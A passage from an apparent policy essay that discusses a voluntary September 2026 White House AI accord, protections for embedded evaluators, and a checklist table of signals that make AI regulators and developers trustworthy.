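The White House accord of September 2026 uses some of the same methods, but it is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, six companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed.

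The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose both. The board committee may help, since directors don't want shareholders to blame them for a disaster they had been warned about. But no court can enforce the promises, which President Trump called "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the report lists which of the six companies have hired an auditor, and whom they hired, outsiders will at least be able to see which companies kept this promise.

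Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, have got further. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September, and evaluators have already found weaknesses at OpenAI, though in December they still lacked some of the promised access. A company that can withdraw access has power over its evaluators even if it doesn't pay them, because it may refuse to readmit an evaluator who writes a harsh report.

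A law could fix this without giving officials much more power. It could require developers to admit an evaluator from an approved list, forbid them to remove one because of an unwelcome finding, and let the evaluator publish a summary without the company's consent. Officials would still control the list, so they would have to publish the criteria for getting on it.

### A checklist for trust

Conditional trust needs a record that people can check. Outsiders could observe whether each condition below has been met, at least if the law required disclosure. Meeting a condition should count for more when the regulator or developer had something to lose by it. Fining the president's largest donor is better evidence that a regulator can be trusted than fining an unpopular start-up, and delaying a model nobody wanted is no evidence that a developer can be trusted.

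| | More trust in a regulator if it… | More trust in a developer if it… |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons** | publishes why it acted, and why it decided not to | publishes its safety tests, including the ones its models failed |
| **Costly decisions** | has stopped or fined a company with powerful friends | has held back a profitable model, with dates that outsiders could check |
| **Equal treatment** | treats companies that have quarrelled with the government like the rest | asks for the same rules in private letters as in public essays |
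| **Outside checks** | lets independent experts repeat some of its inspections | can't choose its auditor or remove one for a bad report |
| **Money** | has a budget that neither the industry nor one politician can cut off | has enough assets and insurance to pay for the accidents it could plausibly cause |
| **Staff** | makes officials wait before they join a company they supervised | lets any employee report a danger, and has kept on those who did |
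| **Mistakes** | obeys when a court overturns its decisions | reports its own incidents before someone else discovers them |
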